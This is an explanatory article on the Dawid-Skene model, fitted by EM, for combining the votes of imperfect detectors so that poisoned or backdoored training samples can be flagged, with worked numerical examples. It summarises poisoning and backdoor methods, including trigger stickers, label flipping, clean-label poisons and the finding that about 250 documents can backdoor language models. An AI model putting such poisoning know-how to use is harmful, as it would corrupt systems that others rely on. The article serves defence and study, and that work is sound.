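# The Dawid-Skene model for combining imperfect detectors, and its use in flagging poisoned training samples

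## Poisoned training data and the detectors that look for it

The Dawid-Skene model is a statistical model for combining the yes-or-no votes of several imperfect judges when nobody knows the right answers. It could be used to screen training data, the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. Several programs would each vote on whether an example looks tampered with, and the model would combine their conflicting votes to help decide which examples to delete.

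### Poisoning, backdoors and label noise

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training samples to change what a model learns. It is possible because dataset builders gather much of their material from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how an outsider can leave corrupted files on web pages for a scraper to collect, or send samples directly to a system that learns from its users. It gives the example of SpamBayes, a spam filter that an attacker can train to treat legitimate email as spam by filling spam messages with words from legitimate email. Some attacks are untargeted and degrade the model's overall performance, while others target a particular input or person.

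A backdoor is a behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, give the example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a traffic system read "go". Without the sticker the system works correctly, so ordinary testing gives little warning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared backdoors with simple label flipping on two datasets of small greyscale images. Label flipping visibly lowered the models' accuracy. The backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of triggered images, yet accuracy on normal images never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points. A developer who suspects a backdoor therefore has reason to examine the training samples themselves.

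In a dirty-label attack, the attacker might add the trigger to a picture of a dog and change its label to "cat". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of cats and leaves their labels alone. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) describes clean-label poisons as harder to find, because content and label agree, but also harder to use, because the attacker has to corrupt a larger share of the data. Other attacks change only labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Flipping 1,500 labels was enough to make the model classify 99.7% of triggered images from one class as the class the attacker wanted.

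Label noise means unintentional labeling errors, such as a tired annotator's mistakes. To a defender, it looks much like dirty-label poisoning, and Dey and Islam describe their own audit for flipped labels as, mechanically, a label-error finder. But nobody chooses noisy samples for their effect on the model, gives them a shared trigger, or adjusts them to get past a filter. Clean-label poisons also have correct labels, so a label-error finder has no error to find. Experiments on label noise are therefore a better guide to dirty-label and label-only attacks than to clean-label ones.

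### What the detectors measure

A sample-level detector gives each sample in a training set a suspicion score. Many detectors work on internal representations, the lists of numbers a neural network computes from an input before producing its answer. Spectral Signatures, an early method, finds the direction along which the representations of one class vary most and treats samples far out along that direction as outliers. SPECTRE adds a more robust estimate of the class's normal spread, because poisoned samples distort a naive estimate.

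Activation Clustering also works class by class, but it looks for groups. As Guo and colleagues explain, it splits the samples of each class into two clusters and compares their sizes. A clean class tends to split roughly in half. If one cluster is much smaller, the method labels it as poison. It does badly when poisons are very rare, because its clustering algorithm works poorly on groups of very unequal size.

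Nearest-neighbour detectors compare a sample with the samples most similar to it. Dey and Islam use the simple score

d = (number of the k nearest neighbours with a different label) / k,

so that a score above 0.5 means that most neighbours disagree with the sample's label. Other versions ignore labels and measure how isolated a sample is. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) applied several of these to pairs of images and captions, and one score changed direction along the way: poisons tended to score high when they were rare and low when they made up 10% of the data.

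Training loss measures how badly a model fits the answer attached to a sample. Wrong labels are hard to fit, so high loss is a standard warning sign for them. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a passage, and a strange string of characters used as a trigger should raise it. But poisoned samples can score lower than clean ones on both measures. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found lower perplexity in poisoned examples for language models on all three tasks it tested, and lower loss once the model had trained on them.

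A language model can also act as a judge, checking each sample against written instructions. The judge in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) rated question-and-answer pairs on task alignment, responsiveness, safety, confidentiality and adherence to safeguards. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a judge look through 1,000 samples for suspicious themes and then remove the samples that matched them. The instructions matter a good deal. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), a judge checked whether solutions were correct and free of malicious content. The same model missed almost 86% of the poisons from one kind of attack when it answered immediately, but 3.75% when it reasoned first.

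There are other detectors too. *GradSentry* (2026) introduced a score based on each sample's gradient, which is the change the sample would make to the model's parameters. Lin and colleagues add random noise to an image and measure how much the model's predictions change, on the theory that a trigger keeps the prediction steady.

These methods measure different things, so they fail on different attacks. A check for odd pixels can't find an attack that changes only labels, a check for wrong labels can't find a clean-label attack, and a judge has little reason to flag poison that is polite and well written. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, ran eight existing detectors against up to twelve attacks on three image datasets, and each detector failed on at least one attack in every dataset. On CIFAR-10, PSBD caught all the poisoned samples from one attack but only 0.2% of those from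 another. *SoK* (2025), which reviews 183 papers and adds more than 3,000 experiments of its own, also reports that the effectiveness of backdoor defences varies dramatically between settings. A published error rate is therefore a poor substitute for the error rate on the dataset at hand.

The detectors' scores are also on different scales, so averaging a distance, a log-probability and a judge's verdict makes little sense. Even a single detector's scores can differ in scale between classes. SPECTRE fits each class separately, and when Dey and Islam at first applied one cut-off to its scores across the whole dataset, 2,372 of the 2,728 deletions fell outside the class that held all but one of the 1,500 poisons. Making the same number of deletions inside that class raised the share of poisons caught from 23% to about 80%. A common solution is to give each detector its own threshold and keep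 only its vote (1 for suspicious, 0 for clean). This discards some information, and a badly placed threshold can turn good scores into poor votes.

To measure the detectors' accuracy on its own dataset, the defender would need samples verified as clean or poisoned. Dey and Islam assume the defender has none and does not know whether an attack took place. Yang and colleagues allow a small set of verified clean images, 30 per class by default. These let the defender estimate how often a detector raises false alarms, but estimating how many poisons it catches requires verified poisons. If one sample in 200 is poisoned, a person inspecting samples at random would have to check about 10,000 to find 50 poisons, and would have to recognise clean-label poisons by sight. The defender could instead plant poisons of a known type, but the resulting estimates would hold for that type, which may have little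 in common with the actual attack.

### Votes, error rates and prevalence

The defender ends up with a table that has one row per training sample and one column per detector. The entries here are invented:

| Sample | Representation outlier | Nearest neighbours | Training loss | Language-model judge | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | unknown |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | unknown |
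| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unknown |

The last column is the latent label, the true but unobserved state of each item. Write Y = 1 for a poisoned item and Y = 0 for a clean one, and V for the vote of one detector. Two probabilities then describe the detector, defined here as in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021):

- True-positive rate, TPR = P(V = 1 | Y = 1): the probability that the detector flags a poisoned item. Other names for it are recall and sensitivity.
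- False-positive rate, FPR = P(V = 1 | Y = 0): the probability that it flags a clean item, also known as the false-alarm rate.

TPR, FPR, 1 − TPR and 1 − FPR make up the detector's confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each vote for each true label. Prevalence, written π, is the share of items that are truly positive, which here is the poison rate.

A person deciding what to delete wants to know something else, namely how likely a flagged item is to be poisoned. This is the precision of the detector, and it depends on prevalence as well as on the two error rates:

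precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

If 250 of 50,000 samples are poisoned, π is 0.005. A detector with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 would flag about 225 of the poisoned samples and about 2,488 of the 49,750 clean ones. Only about 8% of its roughly 2,713 flags would be correct, even though both of its rates look respectable.

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the effect makes the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for programs that watch computer systems for break-ins. The same arithmetic applies here. Even if the detector caught every poisoned sample, its precision would rise only to about 9%. For half of its flags to be correct at the original TPR, the defender would have to lower the FPR to about 0.45%.

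Experiments can hide the problem by using more poison than a real attacker would. At a poison rate of 5%, common in Yang and colleagues' tests, 49% of the same detector's flags would be correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare threats but warns that both can mislead when the test data contain too many positives. Real poison rates may be far lower. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents compromised language models of every size they tested, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If 250 of ten million documents were poisoned, only about one in 2,200 of the detector's flags would be correct.

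### Union, intersection and majority vote

Using several detectors should help, and there are three obvious ways to do it. The union flags an item if any detector flags it, the intersection flags it only if all of them do, and majority vote flags it if more than half do. Suppose the defender has three detectors, each with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, and suppose that once the true label is fixed they err independently of each other. On the dataset with 250 poisons the expected results are:

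| Rule | Poisons flagged | Clean samples flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 225 | 2,488 | 8% |
| Union of three | 250 | 7,096 | 3% |
| Majority of three | 243 | 361 | 40% |
| Intersection of three | 182 | 6 | 97% |

The union misses almost no poisons but discards 14% of the clean data, while the intersection misses more than a quarter of the poisons. Adding detectors makes both problems worse. With ten of the same quality, the union would flag 40% of the clean samples and the intersection would catch only 35% of the poisons. If even one detector catches none of the poisons, neither does the intersection. In this example, majority vote catches more poisons and flags fewer clean samples than any single detector. All of these figures assume that the detectors' errors are independent. If three detectors always made the same mistakes, combining them would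 be no better than using one.

The example also favors majority vote because the three detectors are equally good. Suppose instead that detector A is strong, catching 90% of poisons and flagging 1% of clean samples, while B and C are weak, each catching 60% of poisons and flagging 20% of clean samples. The majority vote would then flag 198 poisons and about 2,150 clean samples. Detector A alone would flag 225 poisons and about 500 clean samples, so the defender would get a worse result by also running B and C and taking a vote.

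Majority vote goes wrong when the detectors disagree, because it gives them equal weight. A flag from A is 90 times as likely on a poisoned sample as on a clean one, while a flag from B or C is only three times as likely. When only A flags a sample, the chance that it is poisoned is about 10%, twenty times the prevalence, but majority vote keeps the sample. When only B and C flag a sample, the chance is about 0.45%, slightly below the prevalence, but majority vote deletes it. Equal weights do even more harm with a detector whose signal points the wrong way, like the perplexity filter in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. A flag from that filter is, if anything, weak evidence that the sample is clean, but majority vote counts it as a full vote for poison.

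Better weights require the TPR and FPR of every detector. The usual way to get these rates is to compare the detectors' votes with true labels, but the defender has only the votes in the table. The question behind the Dawid-Skene model is whether the rates can be estimated from those votes alone.

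## The model and its estimation, step by step

### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

The Dawid-Skene model comes from medicine, where clinicians make mistakes in patient records and often nobody can establish the correct entry afterwards. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (*Applied Statistics*, 1979), Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates without knowing the correct entries.

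In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists used a standard form for each of 45 patients to grade the patient's health before surgery on a scale from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist graded every form three times, several weeks apart, and the other four graded each form once, giving seven grades per patient and 315 in all. The patients correspond to training samples and the anaesthetists to detectors.

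Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to these data with a newer method. They estimated that 38% of the patients belonged in grade 1, 41% in grade 2, 14% in grade 3 and 8% in grade 4. By their estimates, all five anaesthetists were fairly accurate, and most of their errors were off by a single grade. When a patient's true grade was 1, for example, the first anaesthetist had an estimated probability of 0.86 of giving a 1 and 0.10 of giving a 2. For 40 of the 45 patients, the estimates left almost no doubt about the grade. One of the other five had received three 1s and four 2s, and had estimated probabilities of 0.40 for grade 1 and 0.60 for grade 2.

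Skene also took part in a larger study, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), which asked ten anaesthetists to judge 200 patients and again estimated each patient's "true" category by maximum likelihood. Nobody knew the correct grades for the 45 patients or the 200, so we can't tell from these results how often the estimated grades were right.

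### How the votes arise

The model assumes that a random process generates the table of votes. The items are numbered i = 1, ..., n and the detectors j = 1, ..., m. Item i is positive (Yᵢ = 1) with probability π, the prevalence, and otherwise negative (Yᵢ = 0). Detector j's vote on item i, Vᵢⱼ, is 1 with probability TPRⱼ if the item is positive and with probability FPRⱼ if it is negative.

The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one detector's vote gives no further information about another's. Real judges often break this assumption. *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, a worked example for programmers, warns that judges tend to make the same mistakes on hard items, which makes the model's conclusions too confident.

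With m detectors there are 2m + 1 unknown numbers, namely the prevalence and two rates for each detector. To estimate them, write down how probable the observed votes are for any given values. If item i is positive, the probability of its whole row of votes is

Lᵢ(1) = ∏ⱼ TPRⱼ^Vᵢⱼ × (1 − TPRⱼ)^(1 − Vᵢⱼ),

where ∏ⱼ means "multiply over all detectors". The exponents are only a switch: a vote of 1 contributes the factor TPRⱼ and a vote of 0 contributes 1 − TPRⱼ. If the item is negative, the probability is

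Lᵢ(0) = ∏ⱼ FPRⱼ^Vᵢⱼ × (1 − FPRⱼ)^(1 − Vᵢⱼ).

Since the true label is unknown, the model averages over the two possibilities. The likelihood, which is the probability of the entire table, is then

likelihood = ∏ᵢ [π × Lᵢ(1) + (1 − π) × Lᵢ(0)].

Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the values of π, TPRⱼ and FPRⱼ that make this product as large as possible.

The anaesthetists needed four classes rather than two. With K classes, πₖ is the share of items in class k, and θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that detector j gives the answer l to an item whose true class is k. The numbers θⱼ(k, l) form a table with K rows and K columns, the detector's confusion matrix, and each row adds up to 1. The likelihood becomes

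likelihood = ∏ᵢ Σₖ [πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, Vᵢⱼ)].

With two classes, numbered 0 and 1, θⱼ(1, 1) is the TPR and θⱼ(0, 1) is the FPR.

### The E-step and the M-step

The defender knows neither the true labels nor the detectors' error rates. With the true labels, the defender could find the error rates by counting, and with the error rates, could work out the probability of each label using Bayes' rule. The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) alternates between these two calculations.

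The E-step takes the current estimates of the prevalence and error rates and computes, for each item, the probability that it is positive given its votes. This is the item's posterior, written qᵢ:

qᵢ = π × Lᵢ(1) / [π × Lᵢ(1) + (1 − π) × Lᵢ(0)].

The M-step uses these probabilities to re-estimate the prevalence and the rates:

- π = Σᵢ qᵢ / n
- TPRⱼ = Σᵢ qᵢ Vᵢⱼ / Σᵢ qᵢ
- FPRⱼ = Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ) Vᵢⱼ / Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ)

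These are counts made with fractions of items, so an item with a posterior of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a positive item and 0.3 of a negative one. The estimated TPR is the number of positive items that the detector flagged, divided by the total number of positive items.

The formulas come from the likelihood that would apply if the labels were known. Its logarithm is a sum, and averaging that sum over the uncertain labels gives

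Σᵢ qᵢ [log π + log Lᵢ(1)] + Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ) [log(1 − π) + log Lᵢ(0)].

The only terms that involve TPRⱼ are qᵢVᵢⱼ log TPRⱼ and qᵢ(1 − Vᵢⱼ) log(1 − TPRⱼ), summed over the items. Setting the derivative with respect to TPRⱼ to zero gives

Σᵢ qᵢVᵢⱼ / TPRⱼ = Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − Vᵢⱼ) / (1 − TPRⱼ),

and solving this for TPRⱼ gives the formula in the M-step. The other two formulas follow in the same way.

For K classes, qᵢ(k) is the probability that item i belongs to class k. The E-step computes

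qᵢ(k) = πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, Vᵢⱼ) / Σₕ [πₕ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(h, Vᵢⱼ)],

where h runs over all the classes. In the M-step, πₖ is the average of qᵢ(k) over the items. The new θⱼ(k, l) is the sum of qᵢ(k) over the items to which detector j gave the answer l, divided by the sum of qᵢ(k) over all items.

A round of EM never lowers the likelihood. The averaged sum above, plus a term that depends only on the posteriors, is never larger than the log-likelihood. The E-step sets the posteriors so that the two are equal at the current estimates. The M-step then maximizes the averaged sum, and the log-likelihood must rise by at least as much. Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to get their estimates, but the peak it reaches may not be the highest.

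### The E-step as a weighted vote

With two classes, the E-step is a vote in which each detector has its own weights. Instead of the probability q, take the odds q / (1 − q), and then the logarithm of the odds. Bayes' rule turns into a sum:

log[qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)] = log[π / (1 − π)] + Σⱼ wⱼ,

where the weight wⱼ depends on how detector j voted:

- after a vote of 1, wⱼ = log(TPRⱼ / FPRⱼ)
- after a vote of 0, wⱼ = log[(1 − TPRⱼ) / (1 − FPRⱼ)]

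The first weight is large when the detector flags positive items far more often than negative ones. The second is strongly negative when the detector rarely misses a positive item, because the absence of a flag is then good evidence that the item is clean.

Suppose that 2% of the samples are poisoned and that the defender has three detectors with the rates below. The weights use natural logarithms.

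| Detector | TPR | FPR | Weight of a vote of 1 | Weight of a vote of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | +2.890 | −2.251 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.10 | +1.946 | −1.099 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | +1.099 | −0.693 |

Every sample starts at log(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.892, because poison is rare. If A and B flag a sample and C doesn't, the votes are (1, 1, 0) and the total is

−3.892 + 2.890 + 1.946 − 0.693 = 0.251.

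Going back from logarithms to odds gives 9 to 7, and so a posterior of 9/16, or 0.5625. If B and C flag the sample and A doesn't, the votes are (0, 1, 1) and the total is

−3.892 − 2.251 + 1.946 + 1.099 = −3.098,

which corresponds to a posterior of about 0.043. Majority vote flags both samples, but the first is 13 times as likely to be poisoned as the second. Most of the difference comes from A. Changing A's vote from 1 to 0 lowers the total by 5.14, while the same change in C's vote lowers it by only 1.79.

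In a dataset of 10,000 samples with exactly these rates, 200 samples would be poisoned. The defender could delete every sample whose posterior is above some cut-off, and the expected results would be:

| Rule | Poisons flagged | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A alone | 180 | 490 |
| Majority vote | 167 | 323 |
| Posterior above 0.25 | 158 | 137 |
| Posterior above 0.5 | 126 | 49 |

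A cut-off of 0.25 keeps the samples that only B and C flagged, so it misses 8 poisons that majority vote catches but avoids deleting 186 clean samples. A cut-off of 0.05 would flag the same samples as detector A alone. The right cut-off depends on how much worse it is to leave a poison in the data than to delete a clean sample. If it is c times as bad, the defender should delete a sample whenever its posterior is above 1 / (1 + c). A cut-off of 0.05 is therefore right when missing a poison is 19 times as bad.

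This rule gives the same answers as majority vote when half of all items are positive, an odd number of detectors vote, and all detectors share one accuracy above one half that is the same for both classes. Unlike majority vote, it can give zero weight to a detector that flags clean and poisoned samples equally often, and negative weight to the flags of a detector that flags clean samples more often than poisoned ones.

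The two weights of one detector can also be very unequal. For example, a specialised detector that recognises only one kind of trigger might have a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.001. Its flag adds 5.70 to the total, more than the flags of A and B together. The absence of its flag subtracts only 0.36, which is appropriate because the detector cannot recognise most attacks.

### One M-step by hand

In practice the defender has to estimate the rates too. Suppose the rates of A, B and C in the example are only the current estimates, and the defender applies them to 100 new samples. Three detectors can produce eight patterns of votes. Samples with the same pattern have the same posterior, so they can share a row.

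| Votes of A, B, C | Samples | Posterior | Expected poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.8852 | 2.656 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.2687 | 0.537 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.0577 | 0.173 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.0432 | 0.086 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 0.0075 | 0.060 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 15 | 0.0021 | 0.032 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 65 | 0.0004 | 0.023 |

The last column is the number of samples multiplied by the posterior. It adds up to 4.69, so the new prevalence is 4.69 / 100, or 4.7%. The other 95.31 samples count as clean.

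Detector A flagged the samples in the first four rows. These rows contain 2.656 + 1.125 + 0.537 + 0.173 = 4.49 expected poisons, so A's new TPR is 4.49 / 4.69 = 0.957. A flagged 10 samples in all, which leaves 10 − 4.49 = 5.51 expected false alarms and a new FPR of 5.51 / 95.31 = 0.058.

B flagged 15 samples with 3.93 expected poisons, so its new TPR is 0.837 and its new FPR is 11.07 / 95.31 = 0.116. C flagged 22 samples with 3.31 expected poisons, which gives a TPR of 0.706 and an FPR of 0.196.

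The M-step has more than doubled the prevalence estimate because all three detectors flagged 3 of the 100 samples, while the old estimates predicted fewer than one such sample. With the new estimates, the next E-step raises the posterior for the votes (1, 1, 0) from 0.56 to 0.68, and the posterior for (0, 1, 1) from 0.043 to 0.055.

Grouping by pattern also reduces the computation. Ten detectors can produce at most 1,024 patterns, so once a program has counted them, each round processes at most 1,024 patterns, even for a dataset of ten million samples. Pullin and colleagues use this grouping in their software, but point out that it helps less when many votes are missing, because missing votes create many more distinct patterns.

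### Where to start and when to stop

EM needs a first guess. The usual choice, described in *Peerannot* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2024), is to use the majority vote as the initial labels and begin with an M-step. This works well when most detectors are reasonably accurate and the classes are similar in size, but it can work poorly when poison is rare.

Take the 10,000 samples from the earlier example, and suppose each pattern of votes occurs exactly as often as the model predicts. Majority vote labels 490 samples as poisoned, of which 323 are clean. Only B and C flagged 186 of those clean samples. The first M-step treats each one as a poison that A missed, so A, which is the best detector, comes out with the lowest TPR:

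| | Prevalence | TPR of A | TPR of B | TPR of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first M-step | 4.9% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| After the third | 3.7% | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| After the fifth | 3.5% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| True values | 2.0% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The estimates start to recover. After the first M-step, the posterior for the votes (0, 1, 1) is already just below one half, because A's low false-positive rate gives its votes extra weight. A's estimated TPR is rising again by the fourth round, but it takes many more rounds to get near 0.90.

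The problem remains if the defender starts from guessed rates that are the same for every detector. With a starting prevalence of 1%, a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10, the first M-step again ranks A last, with TPRs of 0.67, 0.76 and 0.84 for A, B and C, because C flags the most samples and so takes part in the most agreements. A better start requires some prior knowledge of which detector to trust, for instance from a few trusted examples (items whose true labels somebody has verified).

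If every detector starts with a TPR equal to its FPR, the votes carry no information and every item gets the same posterior. The M-step then sets both rates of each detector to the share of all items it flags, so the rates remain equal and further iterations change nothing. Other starting points can lead EM to a local optimum, where no small change improves the estimates even though better ones exist elsewhere. The usual precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

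Lefort and colleagues repeat the two steps until the likelihood converges. Software may also limit the number of rounds, as does Toloka's `crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene`, part of a library for crowdsourced labels. Stopping too early is a danger when EM is slow. In the example above, a program that stopped once the prevalence changed by less than 0.1 percentage points would stop after the fifth M-step. It would report a prevalence of 3.5% and still rank A's TPR below those of B and C.

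### Missing votes and zero estimates

Not every detector will vote on every sample. For example, a language-model judge may be too expensive to run on the whole dataset. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for a statistical programming language, explains that only the observed votes enter the product over detectors. In the weighted vote, a missing vote adds nothing. In the M-step, the sums for detector j run only over the samples it voted on.

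This treatment assumes that, given the other votes, whether a vote is missing does not depend on the true label. If a judge refuses to answer mainly when a sample contains harmful text, the refusal is evidence about the label. The defender could then record refusal as a third kind of vote, with one probability for poisoned samples and another for clean ones.

Plain EM also often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1. These values are rarely believable, and because the likelihood multiplies probabilities, a single zero rules out a class regardless of the other detectors' outputs.

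In the anaesthetists' data, the second anaesthetist gave a 4 to only three patients, and the 1979 solution placed all three in grade 4. It therefore estimated a zero probability that this anaesthetist would give a 4 to a grade 3 patient. Yet one of the three had received five 3s and only two 4s. Because the model multiplies the probabilities of the ratings, even a hundred more 3s from colleagues would not have moved this patient to grade 3. The refit by Pullin and colleagues avoids zeros and gives the patient a 98% probability of belonging in grade 3. It changes the grades of four patients in total, all among the five it was least certain about.

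The remedy is to add pseudo-counts, a small number of imaginary observations, before dividing:

TPRⱼ = (s₁ + Σᵢ qᵢ Vᵢⱼ) / (s₁ + s₀ + Σᵢ qᵢ),

where s₁ is the number of imaginary positive items that the detector flagged and s₀ the number that it missed. The FPR gets the same treatment with imaginary negative items. By default, Pullin and colleagues use roughly eight imaginary observations for each true class, 60% of them correct. With two classes, that means s₁ = 4.8 and s₀ = 3.2 for the TPR.

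Adding these pseudo-counts to the M-step worked by hand above would lower A's TPR from 0.957 to 0.73, because they add eight imaginary poisons to only 4.69 expected ones. A's FPR would rise from 0.058 to 0.084. In a real dataset with thousands of clean samples, the FPR would hardly change, but the TPR could still depend heavily on the pseudo-counts if only a few dozen samples were poisoned. A defender who uses pseudo-counts should therefore try more than one setting.

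### Swapped class names

The likelihood does not determine which class is called "poisoned". Hanada and Futami (2026) explain in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that, with two classes, swapping the names also swaps the classes' shares and each detector's two rates, but leaves the predicted votes unchanged. In the running example, a solution with 2% poison and a detector A with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 has the same likelihood as one with 98% poison and a detector A with a TPR of 0.05 and an FPR of 0.90. K classes can be named in K! (K factorial) ways, so the anaesthetists' four grades can be named in 24.

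The defender has to settle this with outside information. Hanada and Futami suggest requiring that one chosen annotator have a higher TPR than FPR. For poisoning, the defender could also require that less than half of the data be poisoned. Starting from majority vote usually leads to the intended solution if most detectors are better than chance, and pseudo-counts that favour correct votes also make that solution more likely. These measures don't guarantee that the solution is unique in other respects, which depends on the number and quality of the detectors.

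### Simpler and richer versions

The simplest common variant gives each detector a single accuracy, pⱼ, which applies to positive and negative items alike. It assumes that TPRⱼ = pⱼ and FPRⱼ = 1 − pⱼ, so a flag adds log[pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)] to the total and a vote of 0 subtracts the same amount. This halves the number of rates to estimate, which helps when data are scarce, but the assumption often fails. Pullin and colleagues fitted the full model to the judgments of five dentists who looked for tooth decay on X-rays. Four were very accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at finding decay than at recognising healthy teeth. Only the fifth dentist reported decay on 789 teeth, and a model with a single accuracy per dentist can't show how weak that evidence is.

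Using a single accuracy for each detector is especially risky when poisons are rare. If 2% of the samples are poisoned, a broken detector that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. If it joined A, B and C, the one-parameter model would treat it as the most accurate of the four and subtract 3.89 from every sample's total. With all four accuracies at their true values, the posterior for a sample that A and B flag and C does not would fall from 46% to below 2%. The full model gives the broken detector's failure to flag a sample a weight of zero, because its TPR and FPR are both zero.

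The class-conditional model falls between these two. It estimates a detector's accuracy for each true class and spreads the detector's errors evenly over the wrong answers. With two classes, it is the same as the full model. It does worse on the anaesthetists' four grades, where errors tend to be one grade off. In a cross-validation by Pullin and colleagues, the full model scored 11.7 points higher for predicting left-out patients (standard error 3.2), although they describe the class-conditional model as slightly preferred.

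The Bayesian version treats the prevalence and error rates as uncertain, starting with a prior distribution that describes how plausible different values are before anyone has seen the votes. Stan's suggested priors are equivalent, for two classes, to about six imaginary observations per class with an accuracy of 83%, which is more optimistic than Pullin and colleagues' default. If the priors are flat and the software finds only the single best set of values, it gives the same result as the 1979 algorithm. Normally, though, the software draws thousands of plausible sets of values, computes each item's posterior for every set, and averages the results, so the posteriors reflect uncertainty about the error rates. On the anaesthetists' data, using only the single best set gave the same broad conclusions with much higher confidence, so Pullin and colleagues recommend averaging.

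A Bayesian model can also pool information across detectors when estimating each one's rates. Carpenter (2011), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding*, assumed that the sensitivities and specificities of the people who judged search results came from common distributions, which the model also estimated. The fewer votes a judge had cast, the closer their estimated rates were to the group's. The model could also use known correct labels where they existed. For poisoning detectors, pooling would help most with the TPRs, since there are few poisons from which to estimate them. But it would be misleading for a specialised detector that has little in common with the rest.

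The versions so far treat all items of the same class as equally difficult. GLAD, short for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties", gives each detector an ability αⱼ and each item an easiness βᵢ, which is always positive. As Lefort and colleagues describe it, the probability of a correct vote is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼβᵢ)).

A detector with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.1. A detector with an ability below zero is usually wrong. In the weighted vote, detector j's weight on item i is plus or minus αⱼβᵢ, so on a difficult item all the weights are small and the posterior stays close to the prevalence.

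This is an attractive way to describe subtle poisons, but it requires many estimates. Apart from the prevalence, GLAD has one parameter per detector and one per item. With five detectors and 50,000 samples, that makes 50,005 parameters, and each sample's easiness must be estimated from only five votes. GLAD also has only one ability parameter per detector, so it again assumes that a detector is equally accurate on poisoned and clean samples of the same easiness.

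Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, keep separate sensitivities and specificities and let items vary in how sharply they separate good judges from bad ones and how easily a judge can guess the answer, as well as in difficulty. They argue that the plain Dawid-Skene model corrects for the judges' error rates but fails to reproduce the distribution of votes in real rating data, and that this failure biases any system trained on the results.

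## Theory: when votes alone reveal the error rates

### Agreement beyond chance

In the earlier example of 10,000 samples with 200 poisons and detectors A, B and C, A flags 670 samples on average and B flags 1,120. If the two sets of flags were unrelated, about 75 samples would appear in both, but the model predicts 175. Under conditional independence, the flags are related only because both detectors react to poison, so the surplus of 100 must be due to the poison. The defender can calculate this surplus from the flags without knowing any true labels.

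The plain agreement rate is much less informative. A and B agree on 85.6% of the samples, but unrelated detectors with the same flag rates would agree on 83.6%, because both flag few samples. The covariance of two votes removes this chance agreement. It is the probability that both detectors flag a sample, minus the product of their separate flag rates. For A and B that is 0.0175 − 0.067 × 0.112 = 0.009996, or about the surplus of 100 divided by 10,000.

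The covariance has a simple form in the model. Detector j flags a share π TPRⱼ + (1 − π) FPRⱼ of all samples. Because of conditional independence, detectors j and k both flag a share π TPRⱼTPRₖ + (1 − π) FPRⱼFPRₖ. Subtracting the product of the two flag rates leaves

Cov(Vⱼ, Vₖ) = π(1 − π)(TPRⱼ − FPRⱼ)(TPRₖ − FPRₖ).

Detector j's gap is dⱼ = TPRⱼ − FPRⱼ. The gap is 0.85 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.40 for C. A detector that flags clean and poisoned samples at the same rate has a gap of zero, and its covariance with every other detector is also zero.

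### Counting the unknowns

The defender must find the model's 2m + 1 unknowns from the frequencies of the 2^m possible vote patterns. Only 2^m − 1 of these frequencies are independent, since they add up to 1.

| Detectors | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
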